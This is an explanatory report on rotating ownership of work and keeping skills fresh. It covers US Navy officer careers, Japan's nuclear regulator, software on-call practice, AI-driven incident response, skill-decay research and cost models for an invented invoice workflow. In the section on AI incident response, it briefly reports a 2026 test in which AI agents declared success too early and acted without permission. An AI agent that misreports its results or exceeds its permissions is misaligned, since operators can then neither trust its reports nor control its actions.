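A more immediate reason officers lacked practice was that ships carried more trainees than they needed. The Navy recruits nearly twice as many new officers as its ships need because so few stay the roughly eight years it takes before they can run a department. From 2017 to 2021, ships needed an average of 946 ensigns, and the Navy exceeded that figure by about 800. In early 2020, the USS Mustin needed six trainees and had 18. If they shared the available practice equally, each would have had a third of what the ship was meant to provide.

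Each year about 60 new officers join with a guaranteed option to transfer to another field, such as intelligence, and roughly 90% take it. They compete with the other trainees for time on the bridge. After the collisions, the Navy lengthened the first posting from 24 to 30 months and stopped sending new officers to ships due for long maintenance. GAO points out that the second change may have made the crowding worse, because it left fewer ships to put new officers on.

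Crowding and rotation are separate problems, though each can make the other worse. If engineers didn't have to learn to drive ships, fewer people would compete for time practising it. Junior officers also told GAO that they would be more likely to stay in a specialised career, and if they did, the Navy could recruit fewer new officers. But if a navy specialised and still recruited too many people, they would still get too little practice.

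Adding a seventh and an eighth owner to the invoice rotation for extra safety would thin out everyone's practice in the same way.

Poor maintenance is another possible cause. Fierro argues in *The Surface Warfare Officer Career Path* that the Navy has often funded only about 65% of the upkeep its surface ships need, and that even perfect engineers could not make up for the shortfall. Fierro, a retired captain who served four tours in ships' engineering posts, also blames a decision about 20 years ago to save money by dropping the entry-level course for new officers. The Navy has since restored that training.

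### Alternating between ships and reactors

About 14% of new surface officers in the Navy train to run the nuclear reactors on aircraft carriers. They rotate between unusually different jobs, alternating reactor work with ordinary postings on other ships. The Navy expects them to be as good at the ordinary work as their peers, but when they are about to take command, they have on average less than half as much experience on surface ships.

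One naval officer told GAO that officers lose proficiency in each specialty while they are away from it and have to relearn it every couple of years. Another had spent 36 months of the past 25 years in charge of driving or fighting a ship.

GAO recommended that the Navy reconsider this arrangement. The Navy examined promotion rates, training, test scores and ship-handling, and decided in June 2023 to change nothing. GAO accepted this as an informed decision, but GAO's summary doesn't give the scores. It is therefore unclear how much the well-established loss of experience affects skill. Fierro writes that these officers often go on to successful commands. That could mean the gaps do little harm, or that the Navy picks very able people for nuclear training who would have done even better without the interruptions.

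### Why the Navy kept its generalists

The Navy mainly argues that a captain has to drive the ship, fight with it and lead its crew, and that someone who has worked in only one department is less ready to do all three. Its officials also feared that specialists would communicate less well across departments. GAO asked for evidence, but the officials had no analysis to offer.

In *The Commanding Officer Must Be a Fighting Engineer*, Rob Watts, a captain who has commanded a destroyer, used official biographies to trace the careers of the 148 officers who were first or second in command of the Navy's 74 destroyers on 1 December 2025. At least 82% had changed departments in their junior postings. When they later ran departments, nearly two-thirds ran the same type both times. So most of these supposed generalists had tried different departments early and then narrowed their focus. On 34 of the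 74 ships, one of the top two officers had been a chief engineer.

This shows that the existing path is already something of a compromise. But biographies record where people served, not how well they learned the work. Watts's data also omit everyone who resigned or was never chosen for command, including any who failed because rotation had left them with too little experience.

Fierro recalls that the Navy used to move department heads to a different department for their second tour. That experience led it to adopt part of the compromise, a general policy of keeping them in the same kind of department for both tours.

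Fierro also warns against copying smaller navies. In his experience, British and Australian captains have little background in engineering and rely completely on their chief engineers. Such a captain can't easily tell when the engineer is wrong.

Separate careers caused trouble in the US Navy too. In *Preparing for the Future Fight*, Scott Mobley, a retired captain and historian, describes three decades of feuding between deck officers and engineers before the 1899 merger. The merged corps took nearly two more decades to find a workable balance. Mobley favours a mixed path in which officers would specialise but serve at least one tour outside their specialty, and all of them would study strategy and command at the Naval War College. He credits a similar mixture, which a Navy board recommended after the First World War, with producing the admirals who won the Pacific war. Those admirals had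 many other advantages, so this history does not test whether the mixture was responsible.

The Navy has changed less than its critics wanted. A task force reported on specialisation in December 2022, and the Navy now reviews the career path every year. As of December 2024, the Navy had not told GAO whether it would try a specialised path, even as a pilot. The U.S. Naval Academy's *Surface Warfare Officer* page lists an option for officers to spend at least 36 months on a first ship instead of moving to a second. MyNavy HR's *PERS 41 Community Brief AUG26* (2026), from the Navy's personnel department, describes a new qualification in crewless vessels, which officers would combine with the traditional path.

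The Navy opened two large ship-handling schools, required officers to log their hours and tested them more often. Rielage, in *No Time to Specialize*, credits these training measures with preventing further collisions, with less disruption than a reorganisation would have caused. But another article in the same series, CIMSEC's *SWO Specialization* (2026), cites the grounding of the USS Howard in 2023 and a friendly-fire incident in 2024 as signs that officers still lack proficiency. Serious accidents are too rare for either side to prove much by counting them.

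### Japan's nuclear regulator

Before the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident in March 2011, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's reactors. NISA was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Like other Japanese civil servants, NISA officials typically changed posts every few years, and their next post might have nothing to do with reactors.

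In 2012, two official investigations, one for Japan's parliament and one for its government, criticised NISA's lack of expertise and treated short postings as one reason for it. The parliamentary commission, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, concluded that the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), knew far more than its regulators and used this advantage to resist new requirements.

More expertise at NISA might not have prevented the accident, however. The same commission found that both NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity, but NISA did not make TEPCO act on this. This was largely a failure of independence. Officials who knew more about reactors might have behaved the same way if they still worked for a ministry that promoted nuclear power.

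The investigators recommended remedies for both problems. The government's committee wanted officials to be able to spend a career in nuclear regulation, with better conditions, longer practical training and exchanges with research institutes. The parliamentary commission wanted a "no-return rule", with no exceptions, to stop people who joined the new regulator from going back to the bodies that promoted nuclear power.

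Parliament put the rule into the 2012 law that created the Nuclear Regulation Authority. It covers all staff of the authority's secretariat, not just senior officials, and bars transfers to government bodies responsible for promoting nuclear energy. For the first five years, the law allowed exceptions for compelling reasons related to a person's motivation or aptitude.

The rule blocks one route out of the authority so that officials have less reason to please a future employer, but it doesn't set how long anyone must stay in a post. The authority could obey it and still rotate a reactor engineer to a different post every two years. Its 2014 merger with the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, a body of technical specialists, probably did more for its expertise.

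Critics object that the rule makes recruitment harder. An official who joins gives up a range of later jobs, and a ministry may hesitate to send its best people somewhere they can't freely return from. The objection is reasonable, and it is strongest for young generalists who don't yet know whether they want to regulate reactors for life, because they give up much more than a specialist who has already chosen that career.

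In January 2016, a team of foreign regulators sent by the International Atomic Energy Agency reviewed the new authority. The team praised the authority's independence and openness but advised it to attract more competent and experienced staff and to build up its skills. A follow-up team reported progress in 2020. The 2016 advice is consistent with the critics' objection but doesn't confirm it, because a new regulator with a heavy workload would have struggled to find experienced people under any rule.

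### Rickover's objection

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme for about three decades. In "Doing a Job", a 1982 speech at Columbia University, he argued that "complex jobs cannot be accomplished effectively with transients". The Defense Department moved its officers every few years, and he said this guaranteed inexperience because officers had to leave a job when they had only begun to learn it.

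Rickover thought rotation also destroyed accountability. An officer could blame problems on the previous holder of the post and would be gone before the results of his own decisions appeared. Subordinates could hardly be expected to stay committed when they kept having to adapt to a new boss. Rickover wanted people to treat a job as if they owned it and would hold it forever, because he thought people who saw themselves as temporary custodians neglected its long-term needs.

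Rickover objected just as strongly to dividing a job up. When he took over the electrical section of the Navy's Bureau of Ships, before the Second World War, one man handled design, another production, a third maintenance and a fourth money. Design mistakes showed up in production, and production mistakes showed up in maintenance. He made one person responsible for everything to do with each type of equipment. This is a strong argument both for giving the invoice workflow a single owner who understands all of it and against replacing her every two months.

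His own programme is his best evidence, but he also chose his officers personally and trained them very hard, so their long tenure can't fully explain its success. He also said little about the risk that rotation is meant to reduce, which is that an organisation that depends on one person for thirty years has a serious problem when he leaves. The government responded in his case by giving his successors eight-year terms, which is still a kind of rotation.

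Part of Rickover's objection is weaker for an invoice owner, who stays in the department and can't escape the consequences of a bad decision as easily as an officer who has moved to another base. His point about learning is harder to answer. If the workflow takes six weeks to understand, an owner on a two-month turn is competent for about two weeks.

### When rotation does harm

No one has varied the conditions in these cases one at a time, and each case had other causes. The cases still suggest which conditions might cause problems.

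Whether a posting is long enough depends on the job. Thirty months was a reasonable time for an ensign to learn to drive a ship if she got onto the bridge, but far too little if 17 other trainees were waiting for time there. A few years in post left many NISA officials at a disadvantage against engineers who had spent their careers at TEPCO. A company could record how long new owners of the invoice workflow keep asking for help with exceptions. If they need help for most of their turn, the company gets the disruption of rotation but very little competent ownership.

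A long gap between similar posts weakens expertise more when the work in between is unrelated. An officer who moves from weapons to operations still works on the same kind of ship and may see her old department's work every day, but a nuclear-trained officer running a carrier's reactor practises almost none of what she will need to command a destroyer. Nuclear plants guard against this by requiring licensed operators to keep working regular shifts, whereas the Navy's career path allowed gaps of years. This is another reason to give the invoice owner related work, such as purchasing, between turns.

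Rotation is also riskier when everyone rotates. The Navy keeps some permanent experts by promoting experienced sailors to specialist officers who advise the generalists. NISA could call on outside specialists, but too few of its own officials could challenge TEPCO. At the invented company, one person who never rotates could keep the history of the matching rules and check a new owner's changes.

A permanent expert can defeat the purpose of rotation, though. If she handles every difficult invoice, the six owners will learn only the easy ones. She should follow the rule AccComp gave its team leader and help only as a last resort, even if some invoices take longer to pay.

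## How do software teams share responsibility for running systems?

Many software companies leave each system with one team for years and rotate only on-call duty, the job of responding when the system fails. Engineers keep working on the same software between turns. An engineer who finishes her turn on Sunday may spend Monday rewriting the code that failed, whereas a naval officer who changes departments may not touch her old equipment for years.

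Under the older arrangement, developers wrote a program and passed it to a separate operations department, which installed it, monitored it and restored it when it failed. The developers rarely had to deal with faults in their work, and the operators who did could seldom rewrite the program.

### "You build it, you run it"

Amazon stopped separating the building of software from the running of it when it broke up the program behind its website. ACM Queue's *A Conversation with Werner Vogels*, a 2006 interview with the company's chief technology officer, describes a single large program that by 2001 could no longer grow. Its parts competed for the same resources, and nobody clearly owned any of them. Amazon replaced it with hundreds of services, small programs with one job each, such as ranking products by sales. Under the rule "You build it, you run it", one team designs, builds and operates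 each service.

Vogels said the rule had greatly improved the services because developers now dealt every day with their own software and its users, but he gave no figures. Amazon was also splitting a tangled program into simpler ones, a change that would probably have improved quality no matter who ran them.

In *ACM Queue*, a post on an Amazon blog about the interview, Barr describes what the rule means for a new developer. She may get a pager and the on-call schedule on her first day. She quickly learns what the servers are called, what can go wrong and how to fix it. Before long she fixes a fault and realises that a small change to the code would prevent it from recurring and let her sleep. She also learns to write clearer log messages, since she may be the one reading them at night.

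Barr worked for Amazon, and his developer is only an illustration, but the incentive makes sense. A developer who will be on call again next month has a good reason to start a long repair, unlike an invoice owner on a two-month turn.

At Google, dedicated reliability engineers run important services such as Search and Gmail, according to *Being On-Call*, a chapter of guidance by the company's own staff. The developers of those services usually have an on-call rotation too. If a program fails too often, the reliability engineers can, in extreme cases, make its developers handle all the alerts until it improves. Developers can also do an ordinary job rotation, spending six months in a reliability team and going on call with it, according to an interview on the blog of Container Solutions, a consultancy.

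### A turn on call

Suppose eight engineers look after the software that matches invoices, and the warehouse records stop arriving at two in the morning. Monitoring software sends a phone alert to the engineer on call. At Google, an engineer typically has five minutes to respond if the system is urgent and 30 if it is less so. A second engineer may be on call in case the first misses the alert.

The software company Evernote, one of the examples in Google's *On-Call*, wakes an engineer only for problems that need immediate action. It sends an email about problems that can wait until the next working day and only records the rest.

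The engineer first judges how much harm the failure is doing. She opens the playbook, which suggests what to check and try for that kind of alert. She limits the damage before looking for the full cause, perhaps by stopping the software from rejecting every invoice it can't match. Then she works out why the records stopped. If the fault is in the warehouse's own system, she calls the team that runs it.

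At the end of a shift, the engineer on duty emails an account of what happened to the next engineer, who starts by reading it. After a serious failure, the team also writes a "postmortem", a review that sets out the sequence of events, the causes and the changes that might prevent a repeat. Google wants these reviews to focus on events rather than blame. They are especially useful in a rotation because engineers who were off duty during the failure can still learn from it.

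### Too many failures and too few

Google found that dealing with an incident takes six hours on average, including the repair, the search for the cause and the postmortem. It therefore allows at most two incidents in a 12-hour shift. Engineers who handle too many incidents have no time to learn from any of them. Google gives the example of a fictional team that gets five per shift and has time only to stop the immediate damage.

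Google sets a minimum team size by limiting how much time its reliability engineers spend on call. They should spend at least half their time on engineering projects and no more than a quarter on call. With two people on call at once, in week-long shifts, a team needs at least eight engineers. If the team is split between two sites in different time zones so that nobody has to work nights, Google recommends at least six engineers at each site.

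Google also warns about the opposite problem, which it calls "operational underload". Engineers who spend a long time away from a running system can become too confident or not confident enough, and they discover the gaps in their knowledge only when something fails. Google therefore wants every engineer to be on call at least once or twice a quarter. With two people on call each week, a quarter has 26 turns, enough for 26 engineers to take one each or 13 to take two. An invoice owner who waits ten months between turns takes them far less often than Google recommends.

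All of this is company guidance, and Google gives no data on whether engineers who are on call every quarter handle failures better than those on call once a year. Its minimum is also based on turns on call rather than incidents handled. Google wants a typical day to pass without an incident, so an engineer could meet the minimum and still learn very little.

### Practising failures

Google's teams use exercises to make up for missing experience. The best known is the "Wheel of Misfortune", which Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* recommends holding every week (SREs are site reliability engineers). One colleague prepares a scenario, often a real failure from the past, and picks two others to play the on-call engineers. The colleague announces an alert, the pair say what they would check or change, and the colleague tells them what they would see. If they need help from another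 team, the colleague plays that team. After 30 to 60 minutes the pair should have found the cause, and everyone watching has had a chance to work it out.

In another exercise, Google's Search engineers deliberately damage a real system. Every quarter, they discuss what might change and predict how the system will react, then gradually cripple a group of servers and compare the result with their predictions. The exercise regularly uncovers new faults, because the system does not always perform as well as the engineers expect. A finance department could use the same prediction step when it practises on a copy of the invoice software.

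A third exercise comes closest to testing end-to-end understanding. Students imagine that everyone who runs Google News has disappeared on a cruise, and they must work out how the service operates. They trace a reader's request through the system and draw a diagram. Each student then does the same for a system she will be on call for and presents the diagram to a senior engineer, who may discover that his own understanding of the system is out of date.

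Google says handling real failures always teaches more than exercises. New engineers therefore shadow a colleague who is on call. Some teams then reverse the roles: the newcomer handles the alerts, while the experienced engineer diagnoses each problem independently and steps in only to help.

Google describes one new team that used most of these methods to take over three services from colleagues in another city. Four of its seven members had just joined the company. The team practised about two dozen skills, including reversing a faulty software update, and role-played recent incidents. After two months, the three more experienced members shadowed the outgoing team. At three months they took over, with the outgoing team as backup, and the four newcomers joined the rotation later. Google says the services stayed reliable and the cost of the machines fell by 40%, but it chose to publish this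 success story, and there was no comparison team. The team's preparation took longer than an invoice owner's entire turn.

### When AI handles the routine failures

Software engineers now face a version of Bainbridge's problem. Sylvain Kalache, a former reliability engineer at LinkedIn, writes in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (2026) that AI tools can investigate an alert, check recent changes and even make the repair. He is glad that nobody has to get up at night for a routine fault, but handling routine faults is also how engineers safely learn how a system behaves. He predicts that the average time to resolve an incident will fall, but that complex incidents will take much longer because the people handling them will be out of practice.

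Great Circle (2026) raises the more immediate concern that when AI has been doing the work on a service, an engineer's knowledge of it may be six months out of date, even if she is as skilled as ever. She may then miss something odd that she might have noticed if she had worked on the service last week.

Kalache recommends incident simulations, and his employer, Rootly, has partnered with Uptime Labs on them. InfoQ (2026) reports a very similar warning from Uptime Labs, so the two warnings are not independent. Their argument is plausible, but neither Kalache nor Uptime Labs has tested it.

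Average repair time would be a poor test of whether engineers lose skill when AI takes over the easy incidents. Suppose a team has 100 incidents a year. Ninety take an hour each to fix and ten take ten hours each, so the average is 1.9 hours. If AI then fixes the ninety in three minutes each, the overall average drops to about one hour, but the average for incidents that people handle rises from 1.9 hours to ten, even though nobody has become worse at the job. If the engineers do get worse and the hard incidents take 15 hours each, the overall average is still only about 1.5 hours, which looks like an improvement on 1.9. To detect a loss of skill, the team would have to compare incidents of similar difficulty.

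### The case for automated response

The case for automation is very strong for some systems. A service that promises to be available 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter. An engineer who takes five minutes to respond has used more than a third of that time before she starts work. It would be hard to justify making customers wait so that she can practise.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes AI agents that repair a large cloud provider's network. The agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood failures without human help, in minutes instead of hours. They act unnecessarily in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of those mistakes affected customers. Malik, who works on Microsoft's cloud network, also argues that automation frees engineers to study unfamiliar failures and preserves senior engineers' knowledge in written procedures.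 But these are a developer's claims about his own system, and he doesn't say how many incidents they cover.

Some of the design also depends on engineers staying in practice. Malik's system learned its procedures partly by observing engineers as they resolved incidents, and it still passes unfamiliar failures to them. If too many of the agents' repairs fail, the whole system can fall back to giving advice while people do the repairs. The engineers could then have to handle many incidents at once, just after a long period with very few.

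People will probably remain necessary for a while. *Incident-Arena* (2026), an October test of AI agents on 20 realistic repair tasks, found that some repairs did not last and that agents declared success too early or acted without permission. An earlier review of public incident reports, presented at the SREcon conference in 2024, found that people were essential to recovering from failures involving automation.

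### What the studies measured

The closest field study is *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025), which followed eight engineers at Amazon's cloud business who took weekly turns on call. They worked with an AI agent for 17 weeks and 232 incidents. The agent read each alert, consulted the playbook and posted its first assessment, typically within 36 seconds. The engineers still made the decisions. In the second phase, the agent also compared its assessment with the actual repair and suggested improvements to the playbook.

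D'Antonio and Xie report that incidents were resolved faster, but their weekly figures don't show a lasting improvement. Tickets from automatic alarms stayed open for an average of 4.2 days in the first phase and 4.7 in the second, while the average for customer tickets rose from 7.8 days to 9.6. The paper gives no comparable figures from before the agent arrived. Engineers also updated the playbook less often once the agent was suggesting changes, about 14 times per 100 tickets, down from 36. The second phase was busier, which may explain this, and the playbook may have needed fewer additions by then.

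One failure, in an internal software library, was new to everyone. The agent gave the on-call engineer a loosely related page of the playbook, and the engineer solved the problem by intuition and then wrote the missing instructions. D'Antonio and Xie also say that new team members learned faster by following the agent's steps, but they did not test what anyone knew. Newer models have since overtaken the one they used, Claude Sonnet 3.7, so engineers on a similar team today might have even less to do.

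Experiments on learning give some support to Kalache's worry. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and on the next three problems that group did worse than people who had worked alone. But an engineer who has spent years with a system is in a different position from someone practising fractions for a few minutes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the field evidence that AI erodes skill as thin, and notes that research on earlier technologies points the other way.

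*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) says that nobody has measured how people's ability to catch errors changes over the long run. It proposes a randomised trial that tests people without automated help. Waiting for real failures would not be enough, because a change to the system could both cause a failure and make it harder to fix.

Until someone runs such a study, teams have to decide which parts of incident response to hand to AI. In *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a survey of developers, 40.6% wanted AI to help at the start of an incident by identifying which services it affected and which recent changes might have caused it. They did not want AI to change running systems without supervision. This division of work is a sensible way to limit accidents, but engineers may learn less from it, because they find out how services depend on one another by tracing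 failures through them.

AI can also help people practise. *EduSOC* (2026) describes a simulated security centre in which AI plays five teams of colleagues. Students must work out which team has the information they need, and the AI answers their questions without solving the case for them.

A team could treat some real incidents the same way. During working hours, the engineer on call would diagnose routine failures herself. The agent would diagnose them separately and show her its conclusion only if she got stuck or the damage spread. At night the agent would make the repair. This would add some time to each incident, which a company could easily accept for software that matches invoices but not for a service allowed only 13 minutes of downtime a quarter.

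## How often should ownership change hands, and when is it worth the cost?

When turns are short, each owner returns to the workflow before forgetting much, but the company pays for more handovers. The best interval depends on how fast people forget the work and how much each handover costs. Psychologists have studied forgetting for more than a century, but nobody has measured the full cost of handing over an automated workflow, so any calculation of that cost has to start from assumptions.

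### How fast do people forget?

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 results from studies in which people learned a task, stopped doing it and later took a test. They expressed each result as an effect size, d:

d = (average score after the gap − average score at the end of training) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. If d is −1 and scores follow a bell curve, about 84% of freshly trained people would outscore the average person tested after the gap.

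The average effect size (d) was −0.95 across all gaps and −1.27 for gaps of more than a year, though the second figure comes from only three results and the paper's abstract gives −1.4. The paper also says that after a year the average participant performed at less than 92% of their earlier level, but the 92% is probably a percentile. With a d of −1.4, about 92% of freshly trained people would outperform the average person who had been away, so a manager who took the sentence literally would badly underestimate forgetting.

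Longer gaps generally went with bigger losses, but the pattern was irregular. The average was −1.01 after one to seven days, −0.65 after one to three months, −1.39 after three to six months and −1.03 after six months to a year. People don't regain a skill by waiting, so the studies of different gaps must have differed in their tasks, people or tests. A company can't use these figures to judge whether twelve months away is much worse than six.

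Performance fell more on cognitive tasks, which involve problem-solving and decisions (−1.15), than on physical tasks, which involve strength and coordination (−0.75). After a gap, the average person would do worse than about 87% of freshly trained people on a cognitive task and 77% on a physical one. These averages combine gaps of every length. The studies of physical tasks also measured speed more often than the studies of cognitive tasks (28% of results against 13%), and speed held up much better than accuracy. This could explain roughly a quarter of the difference between the two kinds of task. The remaining difference still suggests that forgetting is a bigger concern for an invoice owner, who mainly has to make correct judgements, than for someone who types in supplier details. Casner's airline pilots, who steered well but lost track of where they were, fit the same pattern.

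About 88% of these results came from laboratories. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010) found a smaller average loss of −0.38 for training relevant to organisations. For gaps of more than a day, the average losses ranged from −0.24 to −0.84 and had no clear linear relationship with the length of the gap.

The newest meta-analysis is much larger, with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, and treats time without practice as a continuous variable instead of sorting it into groups. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) estimates that for each month without practice, people's accuracy falls by 0.08 standard deviations and their speed by 0.06. People lost half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and in speed after about 13 months. The dissertation behind this work, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention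 and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), estimates that people lose the whole gain after one to two and a half years.

If the invoice workflow followed the same pattern, an owner who came back after ten months would have lost about three-quarters of the accuracy she had gained, and after 15 months all of it. But it may well not, because the analysis covers only skills that involve movement. Tatel excluded tests that ask people to recite the steps of a procedure or answer multiple-choice questions, since someone can describe a procedure without being able to carry it out. Those tests measure the knowledge an invoice owner needs most. Many of the experiments that Arthur and colleagues reviewed also stopped training after one faultless attempt, whereas an owner practises for months.

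The research therefore gives a company good reason to worry about gaps of a year or more, but it doesn't show how quickly staff lose their understanding of a whole workflow.

### What a change of owner costs

Assume that each of the six employees in the invoice example works full time and is paid for 52 weeks a year. Assume also that each change of owner uses up three working weeks. The new owner spends two weeks learning the workflow, and she and her predecessor spend another week between them on the handover. If a turn lasts L months and n people take turns, then:

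share of one post lost = (12 ÷ L) × 3 ÷ 52

months away between turns = (n − 1) × L

If ownership changes every three months, the four handovers each year take 12 weeks of work. That is about 23% of one post, or 3.8% of the team's time.

| Length of turn | Share of one post | Share of six people's time | Time away between turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 35% | 5.8% | 10 months |
| 3 months | 23% | 3.8% | 15 months |
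| 6 months | 12% | 1.9% | 30 months |
| 12 months | 6% | 1.0% | 60 months |

The schedule that takes the least staff time leaves each person away for five years, long enough to forget most of what they knew. Doubling the length of a turn halves the time spent on handovers but doubles the time between a person's turns. The six employees would need turns of about six weeks to return within 6.5 months, the point at which people in the 2025 meta-analysis had lost half their gain in accuracy. Handovers would then take up more than half of one full-time employee's hours.

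Changing owners can take a lot of time compared with running the workflow, even if 5.8% is a small share of the team's time. A workflow that needs ten hours of human work a week takes 520 hours a year. Counting 40-hour weeks, changing owners every three months would take 480 hours a year. Changing every two months would take 720, so the company would spend more time teaching people to run the workflow than running it.

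These figures leave out the slower work of less practised owners, which the research on software maintenance and other work suggests could be substantial. They may also overstate the effort of later rounds, because people usually relearn a task faster than they first learned it. MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, describes an experiment with 538 students in which those with more training needed proportionately fewer attempts to get back to their earlier level. A long turn might therefore make the next one easier to start. But in a second experiment, on keeping a moving target aligned, students who had practised for eight hours did no better after two years than those who had practised for one. Longer turns build deeper knowledge, but they also lengthen the gaps between turns, when owners may lose that knowledge.

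Staff turnover is another argument against very long turns. If each employee has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that a former owner is still there is 88% after 15 months and 59% after 60 months. With twelve-month turns, the sixth employee would also wait five years for her first turn.

### Fewer owners, practice days or a permanent expert

A company can shorten the gaps without changing owners more often. The next table compares the basic rotation with three ways of doing this, all with six-month turns.

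| Arrangement | Share of one post | Share of six people's time | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six owners take turns | 12% | 1.9% | 30 months |
| Three of the six take turns | 12% | 1.9% | 12 months |
| Six take turns, with a practice day each quarter | 19% | 3.2% | about 3 months |
| Five take turns beside a permanent expert | 22% | 3.6% | 24 months, but none for the expert |

Rotating among three people instead of six reduces the gap between each person's turns from 30 months to 12 without adding handovers, because the number of handovers depends on the length of the turn, not the size of the group. The smaller group provides less cover, however. If each former owner is unavailable 20% of the time, and their absences are independent, both former owners in a group of three will be unavailable 4% of the time. With five former owners, the chance that all are unavailable is 0.03%. The larger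 group's advantage is smaller than these figures suggest, because some of the five will not have touched the workflow for two years and holidays tend to coincide.

With practice days, each of the five employees who don't currently own the workflow returns to it for one day a quarter, twice the time required under the recency rule for research-reactor operators. Together they spend 20 days a year on this, or about 8% of a post. Some of that time goes to work the company needs anyway, such as clearing exceptions, so the added staff time should be lower. Combining practice days with twelve-month turns takes about 13% of a post in total. This is much less staff time than three-month turns without practice days require, and the longest an employee goes without working on the workflow is about three months instead of 15.

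A practice day should resemble a real failure as closely as possible. In the 1998 meta-analysis, people tested in the conditions they had trained in lost much less (−0.94) than people tested in different ones (−2.07). The second figure comes from only four results, but the direction of the difference is plausible. Employees who may one day have to pay suppliers without the software should practise with it switched off.

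A permanent expert gives the company someone with current knowledge whom new owners can ask, but only when she is at work. In the table, she is assumed to spend half a day a week on the workflow, which is 10% of a post. Her colleagues still go two years between turns, and if she leaves, the company has the same problem it would have had without her. An expert therefore works better as an addition to practice days than as a substitute for them.

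This invented company would probably do best to rotate ownership among three people and give the two who are waiting a practice day each quarter. Six-month turns would let all three own the workflow within 18 months. The company could then lengthen the turns to a year, and the scheme would take up about 9% of a post, or 1.5% of the team's time. Longer turns would make even more sense if new owners needed six weeks to learn the workflow instead of two.

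### When is rotation worth paying for?

If a full-time post costs €60,000 a year, the scheme with three owners, twelve-month turns and practice days costs about €5,300 a year. Suppose that without the scheme, the company would have one failure every ten years that nobody on the staff could handle, and that the scheme would halve the damage. It would then break even if such a failure cost about €106,000. A company that pays hundreds of suppliers could plausibly lose that much in a bad week, unless it could stop the software and pay everyone the following Monday.

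Managers should compare rotation with the cheapest alternative, not only with doing nothing. Keeping a permanent owner and having two colleagues each practise once a quarter would cost about €1,800 a year. Rotation adds about €3,500 for the changes of owner, so it is worth the extra money only if it provides a benefit that practice days don't. It might, because owners make real decisions, but no study has compared the two. If practice alone prevented most of the damage, the company would do better to keep its permanent owner.

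Rotation is easiest to justify where a failure would be expensive, the company couldn't wait for outside help, and the workflow changes so often that a former owner's knowledge soon goes out of date.

### A model of keeping people involved

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a closely related choice mathematically, over two periods. A firm uses an AI system that usually does a task better than the firm's worker. It can leave the task to the AI, or it can keep the worker involved, which lowers output now but preserves her skill for when the AI fails. The values below are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

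| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| s | The worker's skill: the share of tasks she would get right alone | 0.5 |
| α | The AI's capability: the share it gets right when it works | 0.8 |
| π | The chance that the AI fails and she has to work alone | 0.2 |
| h | Her engagement, from 0 (left out) to 1 (fully involved) | 0 or 1 |
| δ | How strongly her involvement pulls output towards her own level | 0.05 |
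| γ | How fast she loses skill when left out | 0.3 |
| φ | How fast she learns when involved | 1 |

Output in a period is what the AI and the worker produce together when the AI works, plus what she produces alone when it doesn't:

output = (1 − π)[α + δh(s − α)] + πs

Her skill in the next period depends on how involved she was in this one:

next skill = s + (1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ](α − s)

With 1,000 invoices, the firm gets 740 right if it leaves her out and 728 if it involves her fully. Her skill falls from 0.5 to 0.428 if she is left out and rises to 0.548 if she is involved. In the second period, the AI again fails on about 200 of the 1,000 invoices. She gets about 110 of those right if the firm kept her involved and 86 if it did not, so involving her loses 12 correct invoices in the first period and gains about 24 in the second.

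The worker's distance from the AI's level affects the cost and the benefit equally, so it cancels out. Ignoring wages and treating both periods as equally important, involving her pays if:

π₂(φπ₁ + γ) > δ

Here π₁ and π₂ are the chances of failure in the first and second periods. In the example, the left side is 0.10 and the right side is 0.05. If the AI improved enough to fail less than 10% of the time in the second period, the firm would lose by involving the worker. Singh and colleagues also include the higher wage a more skilled worker earns and give the future less weight. Both make involvement less attractive.

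The equation also reflects Bainbridge's irony that more reliable AI makes it harder to stay skilled. In the example, an engagement of 0.6 keeps the worker's skill constant when the AI fails 20% of the time. When it fails 5% of the time, she needs about 0.86, because she has fewer failures to learn from.

### Reliability and workers who can leave

If workers can't change employers, the firm keeps them involved only so that they can take over when the AI fails. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm therefore reduces their involvement or leaves it unchanged. But when two firms pay the same wages and compete for workers who want jobs that build their skills, Singh and colleagues find that involvement can be highest when the AI is moderately reliable.

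This happens because, in the model, people learn by working alongside a functioning AI and by coping with its failures. The amount they learn is proportional to π(1 − π), which is zero if the AI always works or always fails and greatest if it fails half the time. When failures are rare, involvement teaches workers little, so offering it attracts few of them. As failures become more common, involvement teaches more and the firms offer more of it. Once failures are very common, each worker brings in so little revenue that the firms have little reason to attract her.

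In one of Singh and colleagues' numerical examples, engagement peaks when the AI fails 50% of the time and is zero when it fails less than about 13% of the time. No company would accept a 50% failure rate in software that pays its invoices. The peak also depends on the assumption about how people learn. With other formulas in which people need to see the AI both work and fail, the peak moved to failure rates between about 25% and 75%. When Singh and colleagues assumed that people learn only from a working AI, engagement was highest when the AI almost never failed. The "intermediate reliability" result is therefore an interesting possibility but a poor guide to how reliable a company's software should be.

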